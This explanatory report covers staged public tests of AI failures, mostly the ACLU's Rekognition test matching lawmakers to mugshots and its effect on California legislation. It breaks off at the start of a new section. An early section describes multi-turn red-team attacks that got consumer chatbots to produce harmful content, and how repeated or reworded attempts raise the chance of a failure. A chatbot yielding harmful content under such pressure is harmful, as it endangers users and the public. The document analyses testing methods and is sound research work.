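# Staged tests of AI failures and their effect on policy

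## What a staged test can show

In May and June 2026, researchers for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* attacked four consumer chatbots in long conversations built around the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Roughly one attack in three ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. The resulting policy memo reports that, when given the same request, Anthropic's Claude refused every version of it, Google's Gemini produced the harmful material, Meta's chatbot ended the exchange at the outset, and OpenAI's ChatGPT fell between these extremes.

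In a staged test, someone outside the company behind an AI system sets up a situation to show the public how the system behaves, and usually how it fails. Journalists, campaign groups, politicians and academics run these tests on chatbots, search engines and face recognition software, and they generally want a result such as a new law or a change to the product. The word "staged" describes the method and doesn't imply bad faith.

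The tester controls all five parts of a staged test: the system, the inputs, the settings, the scoring rule and the demand attached to the result. The system may be a consumer app or the API (the interface through which developers reach a model, often without the app's safeguards). The inputs may be photographs, questions or a string of escalating requests. The settings might include the age on the account or the score above which face recognition software reports a match. The scoring rule decides which outputs count as failures. In the Canadian audit, the inputs were multi-turn attacks covering seven harms named in the law, and helping to produce harmful content counted as a failure, just as producing it did. A stricter or looser rule on that point would have changed the "one in three" figure.

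Outsiders test this way because they have few other options. They have what auditors call black-box access, meaning that they can send a system inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access to a model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documentation and the company's own test results. A newspaper has neither, and it also lacks the logs of what users typed and what the system replied. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making companies more secretive about their models, which pushes auditors further towards black-box methods.

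Querying a product lets a tester try an input that nobody has typed yet and watch what the system does, whereas logs record only what has already happened. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as one reason that auditors should have at least black-box access.

### A method from housing and hiring

The technique is much older than the software. In a social-science audit study, researchers send matched testers, alike in every relevant way except one, such as race, to apply for the same flat or job, and compare how landlords or employers treat them. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the design to government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) places its origins in a tradition of social justice and participatory action. The two accounts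 differ in emphasis, and staged tests draw on both traditions, since they are often used both to measure a problem and to campaign for change.

In the postal version, researchers write equivalent résumés and change only the name, using "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. Because they assign the names at random, a gap in the replies is fairly clear evidence that race affected them. Live testers give less clear evidence, since two people always differ in more than one way, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers kept the reporting simple, often using plain percentages, because the results were intended for courts and legislatures.

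Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to algorithms, but noted that an algorithm audit usually targets a single company. The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. Targeting one company makes an audit more like investigative reporting or a prosecution, and the company can be expected to fight back. A more important difference for interpreting the results is that housing testers did roughly what any flat-hunter does, so the percentages gave some indication of ordinary experience. Someone who asks one chatbot the hardest questions they can think of is still using the format of an audit, but the results no longer represent ordinary use.

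Buolamwini (2022), in her MIT doctoral thesis *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, distinguishes two kinds of audit. An algorithmic audit measures a system's performance; her example is Gender Shades, a study of commercial face analysis software. An evocative audit tries to make people feel the human cost of a failure, which she thinks metrics alone cannot do. Its central device is the "counter-demo", a demonstration of a failure that lets other people "bear witness" to it.

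In an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) published by Lit Hub, Buolamwini describes recording herself as she put on a white mask so that a machine would register her face. Until then she had thought of technology demonstrations as celebrations, like Steve Jobs presenting the iPhone with carefully selected examples. She also selected her examples, but to show failures. For her spoken poem "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", she screen-recorded the public demo pages where companies showed off their image software. Google's system labelled a picture of Sojourner Truth, the nineteenth-century campaigner who escaped slavery, "gentleman".

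Buolamwini and her research intern Deborah Raji had earlier run the cast of the film *Black Panther* through five companies' systems and found similar errors, but colleagues mostly smiled at the results because the characters felt remote from everyday life. So Buolamwini switched to women whom people admired. Choosing faces for their effect is a good way to build a counter-demo, but nobody could work out an error rate from the faces in the poem, so the rates had to come from Gender Shades.

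### One failure, a failure rate and ordinary use

A counter-demo shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. That can be enough when the claim being tested is that something never happens, since a few counterexamples refute it. Sandvig and colleagues recount how the researcher Benjamin Edelman found Google Health first in the results for his health-related searches, although Google had publicly denied ever hard-coding its own services to the top. Google changed the results after the publicity. Sandvig and colleagues contrast this with a case in which YouTube recommended a video with a lewd thumbnail after a news clip. One such recommendation could happen for any number of reasons, and it becomes a problem only if the pattern is widespread.

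Identifying patterns requires a failure rate, the share of a test's inputs or responses that the tester scored as failures. This differs from prevalence, which is how often the failure occurs in ordinary use of the product. Public debate often confuses single failures, failure rates and prevalence.

The gap between the first two comes down to counting tries. A chatbot's answers vary, so the same prompt can draw a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. Suppose a response fails with probability p and the tries are independent. One try passes with probability 1 − p, all n tries pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the probability of at least one failure is

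$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a product answers properly 99 times in 100, a tester has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer in 100 independent tries and about a 95% chance in 300. A patient tester will therefore almost certainly get a damning screenshot.

The formula also shows the limits of a test with no failures. A system that fails 3% of the time will have no failures in 100 tries about one time in twenty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. At one failure in 10,000, a hundred tries would produce a failure only about 1% of the time.

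Real prompts also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, therefore give each query its own failure probability pᵢ, and the formula becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

When much of the risk comes from a few very bad queries, a small test set will probably miss them. One remedy is to measure how the worst probabilities grow as the sample grows, and to extrapolate. Using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, this method forecast the probability for the single worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is decent for forecasting rare events, though a factor of ten is still a wide margin.

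*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how much the number of tries can distort a headline. Researchers ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model. After five tries per prompt, 84 prompts had produced an unsafe answer. With more tries per prompt, that number rose to 290, while the share of responses that were unsafe stayed at 0.63%. A tester could truthfully announce that more than three times as many prompts "break" the model, though the model had not changed.

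The step from failure rate to prevalence is larger, and outsiders mostly cannot take it. Say a tester writes 200 prompts and a chatbot fails on 100 of them, a failure rate of 50%. To get prevalence one also needs q, the share of ordinary turns that resemble those prompts, and g, the rate at which the chatbot fails on everything else:

$$\text{prevalence} = 0.5\,q + (1-q)\,g$$

A model that fails on 50% of the prompts in a staged test may produce many or very few such failures in ordinary use, depending on how many ordinary turns resemble the test prompts. If one in a hundred does, those turns alone produce 500 failures per 100,000 turns. If one in a million does, they produce 0.05. The test result is the same in both cases, so the share of similar turns has to be measured from usage logs.

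OpenAI has the logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the company's "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models had handled them badly, with ordinary ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4 the two measures came out like this in four of the categories:

| Type of violation | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 ordinary turns |
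|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The harassment figure on hard prompts is more than 300 times the figure in traffic, as expected from prompts picked for difficulty. It is more troubling that the hard prompts ranked the categories differently from real use. Sexual content failed about a third as often as harassment on the hard prompts but turned up nearly twice as often in real use, and the category with a perfect test score still produced failures in traffic. So one cannot divide a staged failure rate by a constant to get the real rate, or even trust it to rank the problems. The general pattern is hard to doubt, although these are OpenAI's own numbers, scored by its own grading model on a filtered slice of traffic (which excluded API use and business accounts, for instance),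 and outsiders cannot check them.

Companies acknowledge that scores on hard prompts don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September release, warns about its scores on such prompts: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The warning is correct, but a low failure rate in ordinary use can still mean many failures. A service that handled 100 million daily turns at GPT-5.4's harassment rate would produce 63,400 violating replies a day.

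Public conversations can partly substitute for the missing logs. Williams and colleagues also took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write a new final reply to each. The resulting estimates differed from the true rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for an outsider, and probably much closer than a hand-written prompt set would get.

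### Four questions for any test

For any published failure, it is worth finding out who would type that input, which settings the tester used, who judged the answers, and how many tries the tester reports.

Realistic test inputs can be hard to get. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) treats prompts gathered from a product's actual users as the gold standard. Gathering them may be infeasible for Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot whose users include schoolchildren, so the fallback is Khan Academy's own suggested prompts or its dataset of real student conversations. Test prompts should not always imitate typical users, though. Questions about voting should resemble those an ordinary voter would ask, but a test of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison should imitate the rare person who wants to make one. In that case, the rarity of the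 question is no reason to dismiss the result.

Settings can change a test's result as much as the choice of product does. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) put 18 chatbots through adolescent mental health conversations and found an overall failure rate of 43.3% without a "teen-aware" prompt and 24.9% with one. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a company the second, and which one describes real life depends on whether the product has identified the user as a teenager. Amazon's dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union over matching lawmakers' faces to arrest photos was also about a setting. Company tests can also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI runs its hard prompts on the model without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT, so an outsider testing the app may be testing something closer to what people use.

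The way a test is judged also affects its results. SAFE-Teen counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any branch of a scenario. That is defensible for suicide risk, but it raises the failure rate. With three independent branches and a 20% chance of failure in each, the rule gives a rate of 49%. Automatic graders also make clear mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for hateful content dropped from 0.943 to 0.868, and the company traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

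Human readers miss failures too. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports failures in 45 of 194 conversations, most of them recognisable only with the user's own note on how things had turned out. Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures found among 100,000 WildChat conversations. Failures obvious enough to make good television are probably unusual.

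The number of tries is the easiest detail to leave out of a published test. A screenshot of a failure doesn't show whether it happened once in three attempts or once in 300. In OpenAI's test against attackers who adapt over a conversation, the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts in the attacker's budget, so the score can't be interpreted without n. A journalist's result also can't be interpreted without the number of attempts, including the conversations that produced no failure. If a tester rewords the request after each refusal, the tries are no longer independent and the formula above doesn't apply. The count then measures how much work it took to find the failure, which is still worth knowing if the worry is someone equally persistent.

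## Matching lawmakers' faces to arrest photos

On 26 July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, announced that Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police arrest photos of other people. Rekognition is an image analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, sells to anyone with an account. Amazon was marketing it to police at the time, and a sheriff's department in Oregon was already using it to search arrest photos.

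*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) is the ACLU's own account of its test. The testers loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into Rekognition, then searched them for matches to public photos of all 535 members of the House and Senate. Rekognition scored how similar each member's face was to the faces in the arrest photos and returned any pair that scored above a confidence threshold, which the testers left at Amazon's default of 80%. The test cost $12.33.

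The ACLU counted every match as false because the people in the arrest photos were not members of Congress. The 28 matched lawmakers were three senators and 25 representatives from both parties, including the civil rights leader John Lewis and five other members of the Congressional Black Caucus. Snow listed them all by name and asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. The choice of faces was shrewd because the people whose votes the moratorium needed could now imagine police wrongly suspecting them.

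The ACLU's test comes close to what Buolamwini calls an evocative audit, but she picked the faces in her poem for their effect, whereas the ACLU tested every member of Congress and reported every false match, so readers can calculate a failure rate.

### What 28 false matches amount to

Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 lawmakers, or 5.2%. Each search compared one face with 25,000 arrest photos, so the test made 13,375,000 comparisons, and Rekognition got about two in every million wrong. Every match it reported was wrong, which was inevitable because the lawmakers weren't in the gallery.

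Police and their critics have also disagreed about how to calculate the error rate of live facial recognition cameras. *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*, an article by Comparitech, a consumer technology site that reran the ACLU's test in 2020, reports that London's Metropolitan Police put its error rate at one in 1,000. The force had divided its false matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras scanned. Researchers at the University of Essex divided by the number of reported matches instead and got 81%.

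The 5.2% is the figure that matters to someone whose face the police run through a gallery, and it depends heavily on the gallery's size. The formula for repeated attempts on a chatbot applies here, with photos in place of tries. If the software falsely matches a random pair of faces with probability f, a search of N photos produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. A rate of 5.2% with 25,000 photos implies that f is about 2.15 in a million. With that f, the software would have falsely matched about one member of Congress in a gallery of 1,000 photos and about 220 in a gallery of 250,000. The real number would grow somewhat more slowly with gallery size, because some faces resemble many others and the comparisons aren't independent.

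The ACLU's database of 25,000 arrest photos was fairly small. Courthouse News reported in June 2019 that the FBI had 640 million photos in its database. Searching that many photos at the false match rate in the ACLU's test would return more than 1,300 false matches for every face.

The threshold matters at least as much, and the word "confidence" is easy to misread. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes the confidence score for object labels, such as water or palm trees, as indicating the probability that a prediction is correct. Anyone who applied that definition to faces would expect at least four in five matches above 80% to be right. In the ACLU's test, all 28 members had a match above 80%, and every match was wrong. A similarity score measures how alike two pictures look, and the chance that they show the same person also depends on who is in the gallery of photos being searched.

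### A racial gap measured on 28 people

Snow also reported that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. That is 11 of the 28. If race made no difference, each false match would have a 20% chance of falling on a member of colour, and the probability of 11 or more would be

$$\sum_{k=11}^{28}\binom{28}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{28-k}\approx 0.015$$

Members of colour made up 20% of Congress, or about 107 people, so Rekognition falsely matched about 10% of them and about 4% of the white members. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1.5% of the time, which is decent evidence that the gap is real. Its size is much less certain. The ratio of the two rates is 2.6, but with so few false matches the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 5.

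Press coverage misreported the result. Gizmodo gave the error rate for non-white members as 39%, nearly four times the true figure. In fact, 39% was their share of the false matches, not their chance of being falsely matched. Haskins and Mac later wrote in BuzzFeed News that most of the false matches were of officials of colour, but 17 of the 28 were white.

A real gap in the results also needn't mean that the software is worse at telling some faces apart. Suppose Rekognition mostly confuses people of the same race, and people of colour are over-represented in the arrest photos. A Black lawmaker would then have more potential lookalikes than a white one, and so more false matches, even if the software were equally good at telling people apart within each race. Amazon suggested at the time that the ACLU's gallery might have skewed the results. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism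 of its facial recognition technology* countered that Amazon gave no assurance that its customers' galleries were any better. A police force that searches arrest photos would reproduce the skew, and the people it wrongly stopped would be harmed whatever the source of the error.

Nobody can check this explanation against the ACLU's data, because the ACLU didn't publish its gallery. The better evidence on race comes from larger studies, such as Gender Shades and the 2019 tests of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

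### The argument over the threshold

Amazon answered within a day that the ACLU had used the wrong setting and that it guided police customers towards a threshold of 95%. The next day *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* (Wood, 2018), a post by the manager in charge of AI at AWS, raised the figure to 99%. Wood argued that 80% suits many general uses but is wrong for public safety, and that police almost always use the matches to narrow the field before a human decides.

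The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* mocked Amazon for moving its threshold from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. More damagingly, it pointed out that a June 2017 joint post by Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had taught readers how to search arrest photos with Rekognition using a threshold of 85%.

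Amazon ran its own test with a gallery more than 30 times the size of the ACLU's and a 99% threshold, and found no false matches among members of Congress. A bigger gallery should produce more false matches, so the result counts in Rekognition's favour. But Amazon changed both the arrest photos and the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the threshold.

Comparitech's rerun was more useful because it tested the same faces at different thresholds. Comparitech searched for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 members of both houses of the UK Parliament in four random sets of 25,000 arrest photos, then averaged the results. At an 80% threshold, Rekognition falsely matched 32 of the American and 73 of the British politicians, and at 95% it made no false matches.

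Comparitech found 32 false matches to the ACLU's 28 and took this as a sign that Rekognition had got slightly worse in two years. Counts this small often differ by four or more through chance, so the two results are better read as the same. Comparitech also reported a false match rate of 13% for US politicians and 5% for British ones, and asked whether differences in the two groups' appearance affected the results. But its own count of 32 out of 530 US politicians gives a rate of 6%, almost the same as the British rate.

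Comparitech found that 12 politicians had false matches at 90% or higher, six of whom were not white. That result would occur by chance between 0.05% and 2% of the time, depending on how many of the 12 were American. The article gives the racial split only for those 12, and a different cut-off might have given a different share of non-white politicians.

Comparitech found no false matches at a 95% threshold, the first that Amazon named, which suggests that the ACLU would have had little or nothing to announce at that setting. The result is weaker evidence about the much larger galleries that police can search. Comparitech's searches made about 196 million comparisons, and zero failures in n tries is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, which here is about 1.5 in 100 million. At that rate, about one in seven searches of a gallery of 10 million photos would produce a false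 match.

A high threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. To measure this, a tester would have to add a different photo of each politician to the arrest photos. Comparitech didn't do this because it wanted to copy the ACLU's test, so police can't learn from either test how many suspects they would miss at 99%. A detective who gets no results at 99% has an obvious reason to lower the threshold, and Comparitech cites reporting by Gizmodo that police set their own thresholds and don't always follow Amazon's advice.

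The ACLU seems to have had the stronger argument in 2018. Amazon chose the default threshold, sold the product to police with it in place, and had co-written instructions for police work that set the threshold only five points higher. Testing a product on its default settings is a reasonable way to find out what a careless customer will get. But the ACLU didn't show how many customers were careless, so the 28 false matches are best treated as a demonstration that the failure can happen.

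Amazon's point about human review is harder to assess because the ACLU's test didn't include any. A reviewer would probably have rejected many of the 28 matches, but reviewers don't always follow instructions. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 642 (Ting)* (2023), a staff analysis of a later bill, reprints a letter from Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020. Face recognition software had matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his driver's licence. The printout carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead. Police still held him for 30 hours over a theft from a shop he hadn't visited in years.

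### Clearview AI copies the test

In October 2019 Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces built from photos on the public web, produced its own version of the ACLU's test. In *Accuracy Test Report*, Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) wrote that they had followed the ACLU's basic method. The three panellists, a retired chief judge of New York, an AI researcher and a think-tank fellow who wrote about cities, searched for 834 legislators: all 535 members of Congress, 119 state legislators from California and 180 from Texas. They checked whether the two top-ranked results for each legislator showed the right person and found no mistakes, giving Clearview a score of 100%.

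The ACLU and the panel measured different things because they searched different galleries. The ACLU searched for people who weren't in its gallery, so every match was an error, and the test measured how often the software returned one. Clearview's gallery was its whole collection of 2.8 billion web images, which included pictures of the legislators, so the panel measured how often the software finds a person who is in the gallery. In the report, a member of the Texas House did match some arrest photos, and the panel scored the result as correct because the legislator really had been arrested.

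Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Haskins and Mac that his test was harder than the ACLU's because the database was over 100,000 times larger. A larger database contains more lookalikes, but they hardly matter if it also contains a genuine photo of the person. The panel checked only the top two results, and a politician has many photos online, any of which should normally outrank a stranger's. The risk to an innocent person comes when police search for someone whose photo isn't in the database, because the software can then return only lookalikes. Jacob Snow of the ACLU raised this problem with the reporters, and Clearview's report has no data on it.

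Clearview also used a fixed threshold of 99.6%, which may well keep false matches low, but its test couldn't show that. The company still used the result in a sales pitch to the North Miami Police Department. It also advertised on its website that it had scored 100% under the ACLU's method, but removed the ACLU's name in January 2020 after the ACLU complained. A researcher whom Haskins and Mac consulted noted that nobody on the panel appeared to have any experience with face recognition.

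### One in five in Sacramento

In August 2019 the ACLU repeated its test on the California legislature. ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots* reported 26 false matches among 120 lawmakers, again with 25,000 arrest photos. An expert from the University of California, Berkeley verified the results. The release presented the test as support for a bill by Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, that would ban face recognition on police body cameras. Ting was one of the 26 lawmakers falsely matched, and his press officer was one of the release's two media contacts. Defense One's *Face-Recognition Tool Misidentified State Lawmakers as Criminals* quoted Ting as telling a press conference, "We wanted to run this as a demonstration."

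The release named neither Rekognition nor the threshold. Matt Cagle, a lawyer for the ACLU, confirmed that the testers had again used the 80% default, and an Amazon spokeswoman accused the organisation of "knowingly misusing" the product to make headlines. Amazon had a better case this time, because it had been telling police for a year to use 99% and the ACLU could have reported results at both settings. False matches at 99% would have made the campaign for the bill much stronger, and legislators deserved to know if there were none.

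The share of lawmakers with a false match also needs explaining, because it was four times as high as in Congress even though the gallery size and threshold were the same.

| Tester | Lawmakers | Photos in gallery | Threshold | Falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, 2018 | 535, US Congress | 25,000 | 80% | 28 (5.2%) |
| Amazon, 2018 | US Congress | over 750,000 | 99% | 0 |
| ACLU, 2019 | 120, California | 25,000 | 80% | 26 (21.7%) |
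| Comparitech, 2020 | 530, US Congress | 25,000, four times | 80% | 32 on average (6.0%) |
| Comparitech, 2020 | 1,429, UK Parliament | 25,000, four times | 80% | 73 on average (5.1%) |
| Comparitech, 2020 | all 1,959 | 25,000, four times | 95% | 0 |

Chance can't explain why Rekognition falsely matched 26 of the 120 California legislators. At the 2018 rate, there would have been about six false matches, and 26 is far outside the normal range. The legislature's racial make-up alone can't explain the result either. More than half of the 26 were lawmakers of colour, but in the 2018 test Rekognition falsely matched only about 10% of the members of colour. At that rate, there would have been about 12 false matches even if every California legislator had been a person of colour.

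The software may have changed, but that doesn't fit well with Comparitech's results, which were back at 5% to 6% less than a year later. Something about the lawmakers' portraits or this particular set of arrest photos probably made lookalikes more common. If the arrest photos came from California, they might have resembled the state's own politicians more closely than a random set would, but this is a guess that can't be checked without the test data. The headline figure can differ by a factor of four between two tests that appear identical from their descriptions.

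### A ban that lasted three years

Ting's bill, AB 1215, had already passed the Assembly before the test on California's own legislators, so it isn't quite a case of a staged test producing a law. Ting introduced the bill on 21 February 2019, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *The Body Camera Accountability Act (AB 1215)* (2019). The Assembly passed it on 9 May by 45 votes to 17, as the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a states' rights group, recorded the next day. The test came three months after the vote.

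The 2018 test is more likely to have had influence, since campaigners had it from the start. ACLU of Northern California (2019) and some two dozen allied groups wrote to Ting in June with four reasons to support the bill. The first was the constitutional right to walk down the street without identifying oneself, and the second was that police had adopted body cameras to hold officers to account. The third was inaccuracy, for which they cited Gender Shades and then the 28 members of Congress. The last was a poll in which 62% of likely voters wanted body cameras used solely to record how police treat people. The groups did name four of the 28 who had once sat in the California legislature, so that readers in Sacramento would recognise former colleagues.

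Ting relied more heavily on the test. At a Senate committee hearing on 11 June, he cited the 28 false matches as proof that the technology wasn't ready, Courthouse News reported. Police lobbyists replied that officers in California weren't using it widely and couldn't treat a match as probable cause for an arrest. Darryl Lucien, speaking for the Los Angeles Police Protective League, argued that accuracy would improve as cameras did, and asked for amendments instead of a blanket ban.

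As Lucien's argument shows, a ban justified by the software's errors loses its justification if the software improves. The ACLU was aware of this. When the California test came out, Cagle said the cameras would be a disaster for civil rights whether or not the software was accurate. A privacy objection would still apply however accurate the software became, but the part of the case that made the news was the accuracy result, that 26 lawmakers had been matched to mugshots.

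After the August test, Ting e-mailed voters *Are You Next?* (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting), which used his own false match as its main example. ITIF, a technology think tank, told senators in *Banning Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras Will Make Californians Less Safe* (2019) that the bill rested on fallacies and would deprive officers of a quick way to identify people. The Senate passed the bill on 11 September, but only after amending it twice to make the ban temporary (Tenth Amendment Center, 2019). Ting's announcement of the vote put mass surveillance first and the 120-legislator test second (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2019).

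The governor signed the bill on 8 October 2019. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) bars police from using face recognition on footage from cameras that officers wear or carry, lets people sue over violations, and expires on 1 January 2023. It does not cover other sources of images, such as fixed security cameras. One of its six findings is about the misidentification of women, young people and people of colour, and that finding mentions no particular test. The others are about privacy, tracking, the purpose of body cameras and the effect on heavily policed communities.

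Other events in 2019 also encouraged restrictions on face recognition. San Francisco had barred its own departments from using the technology in May. Oregon and New Hampshire had already restricted its use on body cameras. In June Axon, a leading maker of body cameras, said that it wouldn't add face recognition to them, on the advice of its ethics board. The bill would probably have reached the Senate floor even if the test hadn't matched any lawmakers. The California test may have helped the bill there, but the size of the effect is unknown, and it wasn't large enough to secure a permanent ban. Ting later wrote that the bill "only passed with a three year moratorium".

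By the time the ban came up for renewal, the lawmaker tests had almost disappeared from the debate. A 2022 bill to extend the ban indefinitely died in the Senate, even though committee staff had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police. The ban expired on schedule. On 25 April 2023, an Assembly committee considered two competing replacements.

One was a plain renewal. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034 (Wilson)* (2023), the staff analysis, supported it with NIST's tests, a Purdue University dissertation and the known wrongful arrests of Black men. The dissertation had found error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was moving, which is far more relevant to body cameras than tests using clear official portraits. The staff did cite the *New York Times* story about the 28 members of Congress, but only as a source on a newsroom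 shooting in Maryland, in which face recognition had reportedly helped identify the suspect.

The other replacement came from Ting, who now wanted to regulate police use instead of banning it. AB 642 would have let officers search for suspected felons, forbidden them to arrest anyone on a match alone, and required the software to score at least 98% in NIST's tests. Ting reasoned that some limits were worth having because the lapse had left California with none. His former allies disagreed. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups opposed the bill, and Williams wrote that one false match in 10,000 was still too many. In *Progress in the Fight Against Face Surveillance*, the ACLU of Northern California later celebrated defeating it.

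The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a flaw in the 98% rule, and the same flaw applies to Clearview's test. The score measures how often the software includes the right person among its candidates, possibly alongside dozens of others, when that person is in the gallery. It doesn't measure what the software returns when that person is missing. The committee's staff added that one algorithm rated 99% accurate still produced more than twice as many false matches for Black men as for white men. To act on the ACLU's 2018 finding, a legislature would have needed to limit false matches for a given gallery size, which Ting's bill didn't do.

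Both bills failed. Ting's stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The renewal passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 17, with four fewer votes in favour than in 2019, but stopped in the Senate in September 2023. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023), Senator Steve Glazer, one of the 26 lawmakers Rekognition had falsely matched, asked to move it to the inactive file. Senators sometimes make such requests on behalf of a bill's author, so this doesn't prove that he had turned against it, but the false match evidently didn't lead him to save it.

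By June 2024 Ting had narrowed his proposal to one rule, that police could not arrest or search anyone based only on a match. The Assembly approved it 70 to 0. California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024) quotes the Security Industry Association's response to the old evidence, which was that many leading systems were now well over 99% accurate in NIST's evaluations and that claims of inherent racial inaccuracy rested on obsolete or unscientific information. Lucien had predicted roughly this reply five years earlier.

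### Amazon's halt on police use

The ACLU also demanded that Amazon stop selling the technology to police, and in June 2020 Amazon did so for a year. The company said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Fortune (2020) still mentioned the 28 members of Congress when it reported the announcement, two years after the test.

The test is a weak explanation for the halt, though. Amazon had disputed the result from the first day and kept selling Rekognition. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* notes that the head of AWS, Andy Jassy, had defended police use in February. Between then and the halt in June, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests followed. IBM had left the face recognition business the same week as the halt, and House members had just introduced a police reform bill. Shareholders and employees had been asking Amazon to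 stop since June 2018, a month before the ACLU ran its test. The test probably gave all of these people something short and concrete to cite, but it may not deserve more credit than that for the halt.

Amazon extended the halt in May 2021 without an end date, and the Associated Press reported that it gave no reason. The halt doesn't cover all police uses of Rekognition. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon described it as covering police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that it doesn't apply to searches for missing people. That report followed a US Justice Department disclosure about the FBI and Rekognition. Amazon said the disclosure showed no breach of the halt. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee suing Amazon in the UK claims that the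 company broke its promise by selling the service to British police, which Amazon denies.

Rekognition is still on sale. AWS closed its streaming video and bulk image analysis features to new customers in April 2026, but the other features, including face search and comparison, are still available, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Amazon's halt on police use doesn't cover military customers. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarises leaked documents about an upload in early 2024. The documents don't show what threshold the military used or whether anyone reviewed the matches, and AWS said that it can't see its customers' workloads. If so, it can recommend a 99% threshold but can't check whether customers use it, which was the ACLU's complaint in 2018. Saunders (2026), in *Amazon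 Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, reports that a group of Amazon employees responded to the news with a petition to end such sales.

Congress has not passed the moratorium that the ACLU asked for. On 25 September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorises it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). One of its sponsors is Senator Edward Markey, whom Rekognition matched to an arrest photo in 2018. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) discusses the bill alongside real cases instead of staged tests, citing two lawsuits that the ACLU filed this year, in Maryland and Florida, on behalf of people whom police arrested after a false match.

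## Repeated audits that name several companies

Five months before the ACLU searched arrest photos for members of Congress, Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a test that also used politicians' faces. It measured how often software from three companies misclassified people from different groups. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on the same three companies and two new ones. Together, the two tests are the best-controlled evidence available on whether public exposure changes a product.

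### Portraits from six parliaments

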